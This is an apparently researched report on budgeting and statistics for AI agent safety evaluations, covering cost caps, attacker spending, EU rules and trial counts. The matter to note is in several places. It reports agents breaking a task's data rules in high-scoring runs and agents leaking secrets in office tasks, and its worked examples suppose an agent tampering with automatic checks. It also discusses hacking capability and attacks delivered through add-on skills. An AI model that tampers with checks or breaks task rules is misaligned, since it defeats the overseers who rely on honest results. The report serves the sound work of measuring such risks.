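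A cap in dollars or minutes allows different models different numbers of tokens. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of security work on real software, varied the limit per task from $1 to $10 and from 30 to 90 minutes. Raising the time limit from 30 to 60 minutes improved results considerably, and raising it from 60 to 90 helped less. Claude Opus 4.5 cost much more per token than the other models, and more than half of its trials hit the cost cap. It did poorly under low cost limits but could achieve the best results of any model under a sufficient one, so which model looked most capable depended partly on the limit.

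## Which budget should a safety evaluation assume, and who can pay for it?

The right budget for a safety evaluation depends on whose use of the agent the evaluator wants to predict. A criminal group might pay for thousands of attempts at one break-in, while an office worker might stop an agent after a few minutes. Someone ranking models needs to give each one the same budget, and someone looking for the limit of an agent's ability needs a budget so large that increasing it would not change the result.

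### Attackers, users, rankings and ceilings

Evaluators who want to know whether an agent could help someone do serious harm have good reason to assume the most that a plausible attacker would spend. Attackers set their own budgets, so a test with a smaller budget can miss an attack they could afford. But an attacker's budget is in money, which is hard to convert into tokens. Crosley, in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, describes one estimate of $12,500 for a single attempt of 100 million tokens at AISI's simulated network attack. That estimate charged every token at Mythos Preview's output price of $125 per million, although input cost only $25. AISI later reported about $85 for a run of the same length with other models. With $10 million, an attacker could afford 800 attempts at the first price and more than 117,000 at the second.

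For accidents and misbehaviour in everyday work, ordinary users' spending is a better guide. If customers usually let an agent run for one million tokens, a behaviour evaluation of that length estimates how often they will encounter harm. *Beyond Success Rate* makes a similar argument about companies that use agents to investigate attacks. These companies pay for every reasoning step and data query, so the study compares models at fixed cost levels instead of reporting only their best results. However, people may let agents run for longer as prices fall, and an evaluation at the old length would then poorly represent current use.

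Using the same budget for every model suits comparisons between models and estimates of how fast they improve. METR notes that a single budget is enough for most purposes if scores level off at low spending. A low budget can also separate models that would all score near the top with a larger one. But if the curves of score against budget are still rising, or cross, the ranking holds only at the chosen budget.

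Evaluators can find the most an agent can do by raising the budget until the capability curve flattens, without guessing how much anyone can spend. In its time-horizon study, METR aimed for token limits high enough to reach a plateau. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra compute still increases the range of tasks a model can solve. Some curves are still rising at the largest budget an evaluator can afford, and the method then gives only a lower bound on what the agent can do.

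For dangerous capabilities, the attacker's budget is the better one to assume, and finding the point where the curve flattens is useful mainly because it can lower the cost of estimating what an attacker could do. If the curve is flat from 10 million tokens onwards, an evaluator can learn roughly what an attacker with a billion tokens would achieve without paying for a billion, provided the attacker has no better scaffold than the evaluator. For behaviour evaluations, users' budgets make more sense, with some longer trials to cover the heaviest users.

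### How a cap can decide the verdict

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that succeeds in at least 20% of trials. The model in AISI's earlier example succeeds in 5% of trials with a cap of two million tokens and 30% with a cap of 50 million, so it would need the safeguards only if tested under the larger cap. AISI's two success rates are hypothetical, and so is the 20% threshold.

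Even the 5% result is reassuring only if an attacker gets a single try. If every attempt at a login page has a 5% chance of success, an attacker will need 20 attempts on average, or at most 40 million tokens. A threshold based on the attacker's total spending would account for repeated attempts, unlike one based on the success rate per trial.

### What one success costs

Irregular, the security-testing company that worked with AISI on larger budgets, proposes measuring that bill directly. In Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, the expected cost per success is:

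total cost of all trials ÷ number of successful trials

In Irregular's tests, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of trials on a challenge involving a misused cryptographic scheme. Trials cost $3.81 on average, or $224 per success. On a harder challenge, which required moving between machines and exploiting a known flaw, the model succeeded in 4.16% of trials at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Many criminals could afford either sum, though a reader who saw only the success rates might dismiss both results.

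These figures are averages. An attacker who spends $224 on the first challenge has about a 64% chance of success, and would need about $670 for a 95% chance. The estimates can also be very imprecise, because they divide by a small number of successes. Irregular does not report how many trials it ran. If the 4.16% came from one success in 24 trials, a 95% confidence interval for the cost per success would run from about $190 to $38,000.

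Cost per success also depends on when the evaluator stops each trial. With a very small budget per trial, almost every trial ends before the agent can succeed, so the evaluator pays for many failures per success. A larger budget lets more trials succeed, and the cost per success falls. As the budget keeps growing, eventually most of the extra money goes to trials in which the agent has made a fatal mistake or cannot solve the problem, and the cost per success rises again.

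Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at the login page, and tokens cost $1 per million. One attempt succeeds after two million tokens, 19 after four million, ten after eight million and five after 40 million. The other 65 would never succeed, so they run until they reach the cap.

| Cap (tokens) | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 | $200 | $200 |
| 5 million | 20 | $478 | $24 |
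| 10 million | 30 | $858 | $29 |
| 50 million | 35 | $3,608 | $103 |

Reporting only the $103 figure from the longest trials would make the attack look four times as expensive as it needs to be, because a sensible attacker would stop each attempt after five million tokens and start again. AISI therefore recommends calculating the figure at several budgets, and suggests that evaluators can use the lowest point of the curve to decide how much to spend. That works for finding the cheapest attack but not the limit of the agent's ability. In this example, the agent succeeds 20% of the time at the cheapest cap and 35% with more tokens.

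METR calls the same ratio cost-of-pass, and also describes a version that compares the model's cost with a human expert's. This comparison matters for safety because an agent that breaks into a system for $965 adds little to the danger if a hired hacker would do it for $500, but a great deal if the hacker would charge $50,000.

Irregular recommends its measure for attackers who have many possible targets, can retry and lose little when they fail. The measure is poorly suited to a state that wants to enter one specific system undetected, because a single failed attempt may alert the defenders and close the route. In that case, the chance of success within the first few attempts matters more than the price. Even a well-funded state might get only one try at a live network, though it could spend freely beforehand on searching copies of the target's software for flaws.

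Costs are often low in practice. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, most of the challenges agents solved cost less than $10 per success, and several cost less than $1. Cost per success is undefined when an agent never succeeds, so Irregular asks evaluators to report how much they spent before stopping. A task that remains unsolved after $10,000 of spending is much better evidence of safety than one the evaluator abandoned after $2.

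### Budgets larger than any test

Some attackers could spend far more than any evaluator. In *RL for LLMs* (2026), a lecture for a Stanford course, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown calls current safety evaluations "broken" for this reason. He puts their typical budget at under $100 and notes that a dedicated state actor could easily spend $10 million on running a model. Brown's slides do not specify whether the $100 covers one trial or a whole evaluation. The figure fits the cost of one trial in AISI's hacking tests, but many whole evaluations cost thousands of dollars.

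Brown's remedy is to plot scores against compute and project the curve to budgets beyond those tested. In the abstract of a later talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown also proposes updating preparedness frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities, to account for realistic high-compute use. Brown acknowledges that projection has limits. If an agent can work for a month, the only way to be certain what it will do after a month is to run it for that long.

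Cerruti reaches the same conclusion in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* by considering how attackers adapt. They can generate many versions of a prompt, use other models to improve their attacks, and put more compute into whatever seems to be working. Rational attackers will continue as long as the expected payoff exceeds the cost. Cerruti therefore wants developers to state the conditions under which their safety claims hold, including the attacker's effort. A developer might claim, for example, that its safeguards withstood attacks costing up to $1,000, which is much more informative than the word "safe". Cerruti still considers fixed safety checks useful, but insufficient for agents that can search, reason at length and use tools.

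The main difficulty with both proposals is how far evaluators would have to extrapolate. AISI mentions a model that used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. At the per-token price of AISI's $85 runs, a billion tokens would cost about $850, and $10 million would buy almost 12,000 times as many. Performance that rises steadily up to $850 might level off long before $10 million.

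The plateaus in the analysis for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give some reason to expect performance to flatten as budgets grow. But much of that data comes from science and mathematics questions, and AISI's hacking curves were still rising at 50 million tokens. The case for projection is therefore strongest for hacking, where a low cap would hide the most capability. A projection can justify paying for a larger test, but it is weak evidence that an agent is safe at an untested budget.

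Brown's second reason to test at high budgets is that they give an early view of what will soon be cheap. A capability that costs $1 million today "might cost $100 next year", a 10,000-fold fall. The MIRI analysis found that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks fell by a median of 73-fold a year. At that rate, $1 million would fall to about $14,000 after one year and take a little over two years to reach $100. The estimates vary enormously. One weighted average was 32,000-fold a year, but dropped to 27-fold without one outlying dataset. Brown's figure looks too fast for a typical capability, but even the slower rates would put an expensive attack within reach of ordinary criminals in a few years.

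### What the rules require

The most detailed official requirements are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The chapter covers developers of the most advanced models. Signing is optional, because developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules for such models was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

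Developers who sign the Code must use elicitation (technical work to bring out a model's full abilities) that at least matches what relevant misusers could achieve. The elicitation must also match how the developers expect people to use the model. The Code lists adapting test-time compute (the compute a model uses while working on a task) among the methods. Developers must therefore account for both the attacker's budget and the ordinary user's, but the Code leaves them to work out how large each is.

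The Code's provisions on resources are similarly broad. Evaluation teams must receive "adequate compute budgets" that allow for long runs, parallel work and repeats. They must also have enough time, and the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. External evaluators are entitled to adequate resources too. A developer can forgo external evaluators only if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already judged safe, or if a proper search finds nobody qualified.

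The European Commission's text gives a budget for one type of attacker, in a definition that applies to protecting models from theft. This attacker has the skill of about ten experienced security professionals and spends up to €1 million over several months on one operation. The Code does not apply that figure to evaluations, but it would be a reasonable starting point for hacking tests. A tenth of that budget, spent on tokens, would pay for more than 1,000 of AISI's $85 runs.

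The reporting rules could let regulators see when an evaluation had a tight compute cap. Developers must tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited each model and what resources they gave to internal and external evaluators. They may also have to update the report if a later increase in compute changes what the model can do. They have to publish only a summary with high-level descriptions of the results, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The public might therefore see a reassuring score without learning that the agent had only two million tokens per trial.

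American guidance is voluntary. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft about benchmark evaluations (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* encourages evaluators to share transcripts, or at least the configuration of their tests, but it sets no compute budget. Best-practice guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover agent evaluations and refers readers to the CAISI draft, among other documents.

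Developers' policies mostly state an aim rather than a compute budget. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists "full capability elicitation" as a shared element, meaning that developers intend to test models in a way that does not underestimate them. An evaluator could accept that aim and still stop every trial at two million tokens if they believed that more would not help. An outsider could check that belief only with a measured curve of performance against token budget, or a stated attacker budget.

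### What developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared eight developers with the Code's elicitation requirements, using their system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each disclosed something about compute or repeated attempts. The comparison lists nothing on elicitation for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

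| Model | Attempts disclosed | Limit on each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 5 on a virology test | "flexible token constraints" in hacking tests |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 12 on hacking tests | none listed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 10–50 on hacking tests, 50 on tests of deception | 45 minutes or 2 hours on machine-learning research |

The comparison gives no numeric token limit for any of the three. Google DeepMind's figures for machine-learning research are the most useful because they show how it divided a fixed amount of time. It ran either 43 attempts of 45 minutes or 16 attempts of two hours, about 32 hours in total either way. The other entries give the number of attempts but not their length, so readers cannot calculate the total budget from them.

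All three models have since had successors, so these entries describe practice in 2025, and there are signs that it is changing. Irregular says that system cards rarely report costs, but names two exceptions. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 4.5 gave the average cost of a trial and of a successful trial on one hacking benchmark, and OpenAI's update for GPT-5.2 gave costs per success on Irregular's own challenges. According to METR, the card for Anthropic's more recent Opus 5 compares the model's scores with those that humans reached after set amounts of time, such as eight or 40 hours. This comparison makes the result easier to interpret, but readers still can't tell from it how much compute the model had.

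AISI asks evaluators to publish every limit they impose, including tokens, turns, dollars and time. This takes almost no extra work, since evaluators must already know the limits to run the test.

### Who can pay

Large token budgets are affordable for a few trials but expensive for a full evaluation. At $10 per trial, running each of 71 hacking tasks five times would cost about $3,550 per model. Irregular's longer trials of 1,000 turns cost from less than $1 to about $20 for most challenges, but close to $100 for some of the hardest. A government institute or an established company can pay this routinely, though perhaps not for every new model and scaffold.

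Individual researchers have far less money. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, reports awarding 77 small grants worth a little over $50,000 in total, mostly for compute and access to commercial models. The average grant, about $650, would pay for 65 hacking trials at $10 each, too few to attempt each of the 71 tasks once. It could pay for a careful study of one or two tasks, or a replication with small models, but not for an independent check of a leading model's safety report.

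Safety evaluations also have costs beyond tokens. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, describes a request for a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal would have had to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments for information about such flaws. Buying information about just one could cost $50,000 to $100,000, more than the Princeton team spent on its entire leaderboard.

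Free credits from a developer can remove the token bill, which may decide whether a small group can run long trials at all. The Code goes some way towards making this normal by requiring signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to models already on the market. Credits do not pay for staff, and they are of limited use if the evaluator cannot spend them in time. If an interface accepts two million tokens a minute, five trials of 50 million tokens on each of 71 tasks could take about six days, or 25 days when four testers share the interface equally.

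Testers told Axios that they face such restrictions. Some now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release, well short of the 20 business days in the Code. Researchers often share a single connection with a usage cap, which prevents large or thorough evaluations before the deadline. Axios also cites high compute costs as an obstacle, so money is one documented reason for smaller tests. Axios does not identify any evaluation whose conclusion changed because the tests were smaller.

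Credits and early access also make evaluators depend on the companies they test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies share their unreleased models voluntarily and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." Chan attributes the short testing periods, limited access and unaffordable benchmarks to this arrangement. An evaluator who publishes an unwelcome result risks receiving less time or fewer tokens for the next model. Paying its own bills would not remove that risk, because unreleased models are not for sale. The interview shows an incentive to be lenient, but it does not show that any evaluator has softened a finding.

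The Code is meant to limit this influence. It does not count evaluators as independent if they depend financially on the developer, but it also requires developers to give external evaluators resources, including compute. An evaluator that could operate without the developer's support can accept these resources and still count as independent, but a small group that relies on donated credits for most of its work might not qualify. For research on models already on the market, European Commission rules also bar signatories from retaliating against evaluators who follow agreed conditions, and normally from delaying publication by more than 30 business days. These rules do not require a developer to choose the same evaluator for its next model.

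## How many trials does a comparison between agents need?

An agent that solves 33% of a benchmark's tasks may be no better than one that solves 31%, because the same agent often gets a different score when it attempts the same tasks again. Reliably detecting a two-point difference between two coding agents can take about 4,500 trials of each, but a 10-point difference can show up in a single pass through 500 tasks. The number of trials needed also depends on whether the evaluator wants to compare the agents on those particular tasks or on all tasks of the same kind.

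### Identical runs, different scores

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run-to-run variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, then ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every problem, which produced 60,000 transcripts.

The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. For example, Qwen3-32B in one scaffold averaged 23.9%, but single runs scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. Someone who saw only the lowest and highest of those runs could easily conclude that the model had improved by five points.

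Comparisons between agents need repeated runs even at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at 0 the model should always pick the most probable one, so identical runs should give identical results. However, setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread between runs for any of the six pairings of model and scaffold, and the spread grew for four of them. Ten runs are too few to be sure that the increase was real, but they are enough to show that results still vary at temperature 0.

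Lowering the temperature can also change what the evaluation measures. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for software work, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same scaffold. An evaluator who used temperature 0 to run fewer repeats would have added a bias of 11 points and still had random variation of about one point. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against changing the temperature for this purpose.

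Runs diverge at temperature 0 partly because computers round numbers. The rounding depends on the hardware and on how a server groups its requests, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Every later token depends on the text before it, so the runs then drift apart. Two runs of DeepSWE-preview typically first differed at token 5 with the recommended temperature and at token 56 with temperature 0.

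In one example, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, until one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. Most early differences in wording are probably harmless, and we can't tell from one example how often they decide the outcome. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify the variation, but they did not compare tasks of different lengths in their experiments.

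### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Repeated trials also let an evaluator estimate pass@k (at least one success in k trials) and pass^k (success in all k). If an agent attempts a task m times and succeeds c times, the estimators are:

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k)]

pass^k = average over tasks of [C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. Suppose an agent gets past the login page in six of ten trials. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three of those trials. Four of these groups contain only failures, so pass@3, the share with at least one success, is 97%. Twenty contain only successes, so pass^3 is 17%. Cubing the observed success rate of 60% would give 22% for pass^3, and on average this shortcut overestimates it.

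In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving a task on one trial, a 52.9% chance of solving it at least once in five trials, and a 15.5% chance of solving it in all five. The last figure is the relevant one for a company that needs the agent to work every time.

If every task were equally hard for this agent, the figures for five trials would be 88% and 0.5%. The actual figures are much closer together because the agent solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so retrying helps only with the tasks in between.

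### How many runs reveal a real difference?

Suppose two agents' scores each vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and their true scores differ by Δ. After n runs of each agent, the standard error of the difference between their averages is σ√(2/n). By convention, evaluators accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists, which means that the observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the true gap must be a further 0.84 standard errors above it:

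Δ ≥ (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs per agent:

n ≥ 2 × (2.8 × σ ÷ Δ)²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in the study, a two-point gap requires 8.8 runs, which rounds up to 9. A one-point gap requires 36, because halving the gap quadruples the number of runs. Bjarnason and colleagues give these figures for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations they observed:

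| True gap (points) | Runs per agent, σ = 0.7 | Runs per agent, σ = 1.5 | Runs per agent, σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Detecting a two-point gap takes nine runs of 500 tasks, or 4,500 trials per agent, and detecting a one-point gap takes 36 runs, or 18,000 trials. At $1.84 per trial, the average that Kapoor and colleagues paid for their leaderboard, comparing two agents would cost about $17,000 for a two-point gap and $66,000 for a one-point gap. Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that such costs are a problem for academic groups, though they do not document why most papers report a single run.

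If each agent is run once and scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, two equally good agents would differ by at least two points about a third of the time. If one agent were two points better, it would still score lower than the other about one time in six.

Smaller benchmarks need more runs because each run averages over fewer tasks. If agents were equally inconsistent on a 50-task safety test, the standard deviation between runs would be about 4.7 points. Detecting a two-point gap would take almost 90 runs per agent, or about 4,400 trials, nearly the same total as before. Detecting a 10-point gap would take only four runs.

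A few runs on a single task are a poor guide to which agent is better. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They paired three scaffolds with two open-weight models and ran each of the six combinations 52 times. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same combination was larger than the gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. When they compared two scaffolds on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker scaffold came out ahead in 28–44% of possible samples. They estimate that telling two scaffolds apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

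A few attempts were much more useful for getting a good result than for ranking agents. The best rule-abiding program from three attempts was reliably better than the result of a single attempt. An evaluator may therefore need far fewer trials to learn what an attacker could obtain by retrying than to learn which of two agents is more dangerous.

The study also recorded how often agents broke the task's rules about data. They did so in ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores. One combination broke the rules in five of its 52 runs, while two others never did. Even 52 runs of each were too few to settle whether these combinations differ, because if two combinations broke the rules equally often, all five violations would still come from one of them about 6% of the time.

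For two agents that succeed, or misbehave, at rates p and q on one task, the number of independent trials needed for each is:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

It takes about 430 trials of each agent to tell a 5% rate of tampering from a 10% rate, and about 90 to tell 30% from 50%. Rates close to zero need other methods, which the next section covers.

### Evidence from safety tests

The 60,000 transcripts come from coding tasks and open-weight models, so they do not show how much safety scores vary for today's leading agents. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this by testing four agents on ordinary office tasks in which an agent could cause harm. In one, the agent must schedule a meeting about an employee's poor performance without revealing the reason on a calendar that the whole company can see. Each agent attempted each of 110 tasks five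 times.

| Model | Tasks safe in all five trials |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% |

Counting a task as safe if at least one trial was safe reverses the bottom two places, with DeepSeek at 51.8% and Gemini at 46.4%. DeepSeek behaved unsafely at least once on more tasks, but Gemini more often did so in every trial. This reversal rests on a difference of six tasks and could be chance, which is much less likely to explain the 16-task gap in the table. The stricter measure, which requires every trial to be safe, also makes more sense for accidents at work, because a leaked secret stays leaked even if the agent protects it on the next attempt.

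Requiring five safe trials makes the score sensitive to grading errors. Li and colleagues used a judge that agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 90% of 300 transcripts. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe trials, a perfectly safe agent would pass all five on only 77% of tasks. Some of the apparent inconsistency between trials may therefore come from the judge.

Other safety tests have produced steadier totals. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), which attacks agents through the add-on skills they use, repeated part of its evaluation three times. In 27 of 30 risk categories, the number of successful attacks varied by at most one. But each category contains only a few cases, so a difference of one attack can change its rate substantially. The researchers treat the results for single categories as observed patterns, not precise rankings.

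*PASTABench* (2026) tests whether models that monitor an agent's work interrupt it at the right moment. The researchers ran seven open-weight models eight times each on 1,139 transcripts. Most standard deviations were below one point, and the largest was 1.22. These scores vary less between runs than the coding results do, but averaging over that many transcripts hides much of the inconsistency on individual ones. Even if the monitors were as inconsistent on each transcript as the coding agents were on each task, the standard deviation would be only about one point.

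An agent's overall score can stay nearly constant across runs while its results on many individual tasks change. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran one agent five times and found that its overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. This variation is acceptable if an evaluator needs only the average, but not if they must decide whether a particular safeguard works.

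*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) examined the same problem in chatbots. Four small models each received 876 harmful requests at four temperatures and with five random seeds (starting points for random choices). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different verdicts across the 20 combinations. At temperature 0, the verdict still changed for 5–12% of requests, though some of these changes came from the judge. For one model, a single answer matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommends taking more samples when the temperature is higher. These models only wrote replies, and many of the least stable requests involved copyright, so the percentages may not apply to agents that take harmful actions.

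### More tasks or more repeats?

An evaluator who can afford 200 trials might run 200 tasks once or 40 tasks five times. Scores vary partly because some tasks are harder than others, and partly because an agent can succeed in one trial of a task and fail in the next. Let B be the variance between tasks and W the average variance between trials of the same task. With n tasks and m trials of each, the standard error of the average score is:

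standard error = √[B ÷ n + W ÷ (n × m)]

With a fixed budget, n × m does not change, so the second term stays the same however the evaluator divides the trials. The first term shrinks only when the number of tasks grows. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, conclude that evaluators should spread a fixed budget over as many tasks as possible before repeating any.

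Suppose B is 0.15 and W is 0.10 for an agent that succeeds half the time. These values are illustrative, although W is close to the 0.11 implied by the median coding result.

| Design | Total trials | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, once each | 200 | 3.5 |
| 40 tasks, five times each | 200 | 6.5 |
| 40 tasks, once each | 40 | 7.9 |
| 40 tasks, unlimited repeats | unlimited | 6.1 |

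Running 40 tasks five times takes as much compute as running 200 tasks once, but gives nearly twice the error. More repeats can't bring the error for 40 tasks below 6.1 points, because they provide no information about the tasks the evaluator left out. Miller suggests adding repeats only until the within-task variance divided by the number of repeats (W ÷ m) is small compared with the between-task variance (B).

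The calculation changes if the evaluator cares only about the tasks in the test. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For the fixed benchmark, differences in difficulty between tasks add no uncertainty, so B drops out of the formula. Running forty tasks five times each then gives a standard error of 2.2 points. NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. A company that wants to know whether an agent can break into its own network should therefore repeat that one task, while a government that wants to know whether the agent is good at hacking in general needs to test it on more networks.

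Repeating tasks also makes sense when new ones are expensive. If adding a task costs r times as much as running one trial, √(r × W ÷ B) trials per task gives the smallest error for a fixed budget. With the variances above, that is about eight trials when a task costs $1,000 to build and a trial costs $10. When tasks and trials cost about the same, running each task once is best. Evaluators who reuse tasks for many agents can spread the cost of building them, which favours more tasks and fewer repeats.

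Repeating trials helps a comparison between agents on the same tasks more than it helps a single agent's score. If the same tasks are hard for both agents, subtracting one agent's score from the other's on each task removes much of the variation in difficulty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, studied more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the remaining variation between tasks is typically smaller than the variation between trials. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models normally has to be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

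In Miller's power calculation for a 198-question test, increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Asking 1,980 different questions once each would reduce it to about 4.2. New tasks are better than repeats if the evaluator can get them, but repeats are nearly as good when the agents are very similar. In one of Wang's examples, which compares versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point, variation between trials contributed about six times as much to the standard error as variation between tasks. Running each task ten times would then give a standard error only about 11% larger than using ten times as many tasks. Wang's data measure correct answers, so whether harmful behaviour follows the same pattern remains untested.

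Measuring an agent's consistency requires running the same task more than once. Running each task once cannot show whether an agent that protects a secret in one run will protect it in the next, however many tasks there are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency under identical conditions as a separate part of reliability, alongside qualities such as robustness to changed conditions.

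### How much information do correlated trials carry?

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how similar repeated trials of the same task are compared with trials of different tasks:

ρ = B ÷ (B + W)

In the example above it is 0.15 ÷ 0.25, or 0.6. A value near 1 means an agent almost always succeeds on some tasks and almost always fails on others, so repeating a task adds little information. A value near 0 means trials of the same task vary about as much as trials of different tasks.

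Mustahsan and colleagues measured this correlation by running 64 trials per question on two benchmarks of general ability. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, where agents answer questions that require tools and several steps of reasoning, and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES, where they combine information from several documents. The team used only 50 of the 824 FRAMES questions because of the cost.

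The design effect is the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance of an average. For m trials per task, it is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective number of independent trials. Twenty trials of one task with a correlation of 0.3 have a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7, so they provide as much information as 20 ÷ 6.7, or about three, independent trials. Running more trials of that task could never raise the effective number above 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. This adjustment applies when the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about similar tasks. For estimating the success rate on that one task, 20 independent attempts still count as 20.

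Ignoring the correlation between trials of the same question can make error bars far too narrow. Mustahsan and colleagues ran 3,200 trials of GPT-5 with web search across the 50 FRAMES questions and measured a success rate of 77%. A formula in the same paper that assumes all trials are independent would give a margin of error of about 1.5 points. But with a correlation of 0.496 and 64 trials per question, the design effect is about 32, so the 3,200 trials provide about as much information as 100 independent ones. The team's reported confidence interval is much wider, at about 8.5 points either side.

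*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) applies the same statistic to runs grouped by agent set-up instead of by task. The correlation, ρ, is then the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between set-ups, and the reliability of an average over n runs is nρ ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. The paper calculates that reaching a reliability of 0.8, a common standard, takes ten runs when ρ is 0.3 and three when ρ is 0.6. A high correlation is desirable in this case because one run already separates the agents fairly well.

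Results on different tasks can also be correlated if the tasks are similar. Miller shows this with DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large, which corresponds to a design effect of about nine. Forty tasks that use variants of the same login page likewise provide less information than 40 unrelated tasks. The same may be true of BARC-Bench, which used models to generate more tasks from an initial handwritten set. Trials that share a machine or a file can also be correlated, even when they run different tasks.

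## What can a small number of trials say about rare harm and repeated attacks?

If an agent does no harm in 20 trials, its true rate of harm could still be almost 14%. After 300 clean trials it could still be about 1%, which would mean 10,000 harmful events a day in a product that handles a million tasks daily. The outcome of repeated attacks is even harder to predict, because it depends on how vulnerability varies between scenarios, which can't be determined from an average success rate.

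### What zero failures prove

Suppose the agent that repairs the login page tampers with the automatic checks in a share p of all trials. The chance of seeing no tampering in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 20 trials, 0.05^(1/20) is 0.861, so the bound is 13.9%. An agent with a higher rate would complete 20 trials without causing harm less than one time in 20. This does not mean the rate has a 95% chance of being below 13.9%, because that probability also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test.

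For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3. The equation then reduces to n × p ≈ 3, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

| Clean trials | Exact bound | Three divided by n | Events per million tasks at the exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | about 139,000 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | about 29,500 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | about 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
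| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.01% | about 100 |

Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. That would cost about $55,000 at the $1.84 per trial that Kapoor and colleagues paid, and $300,000 at $10 per hacking trial. A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so the evaluator would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

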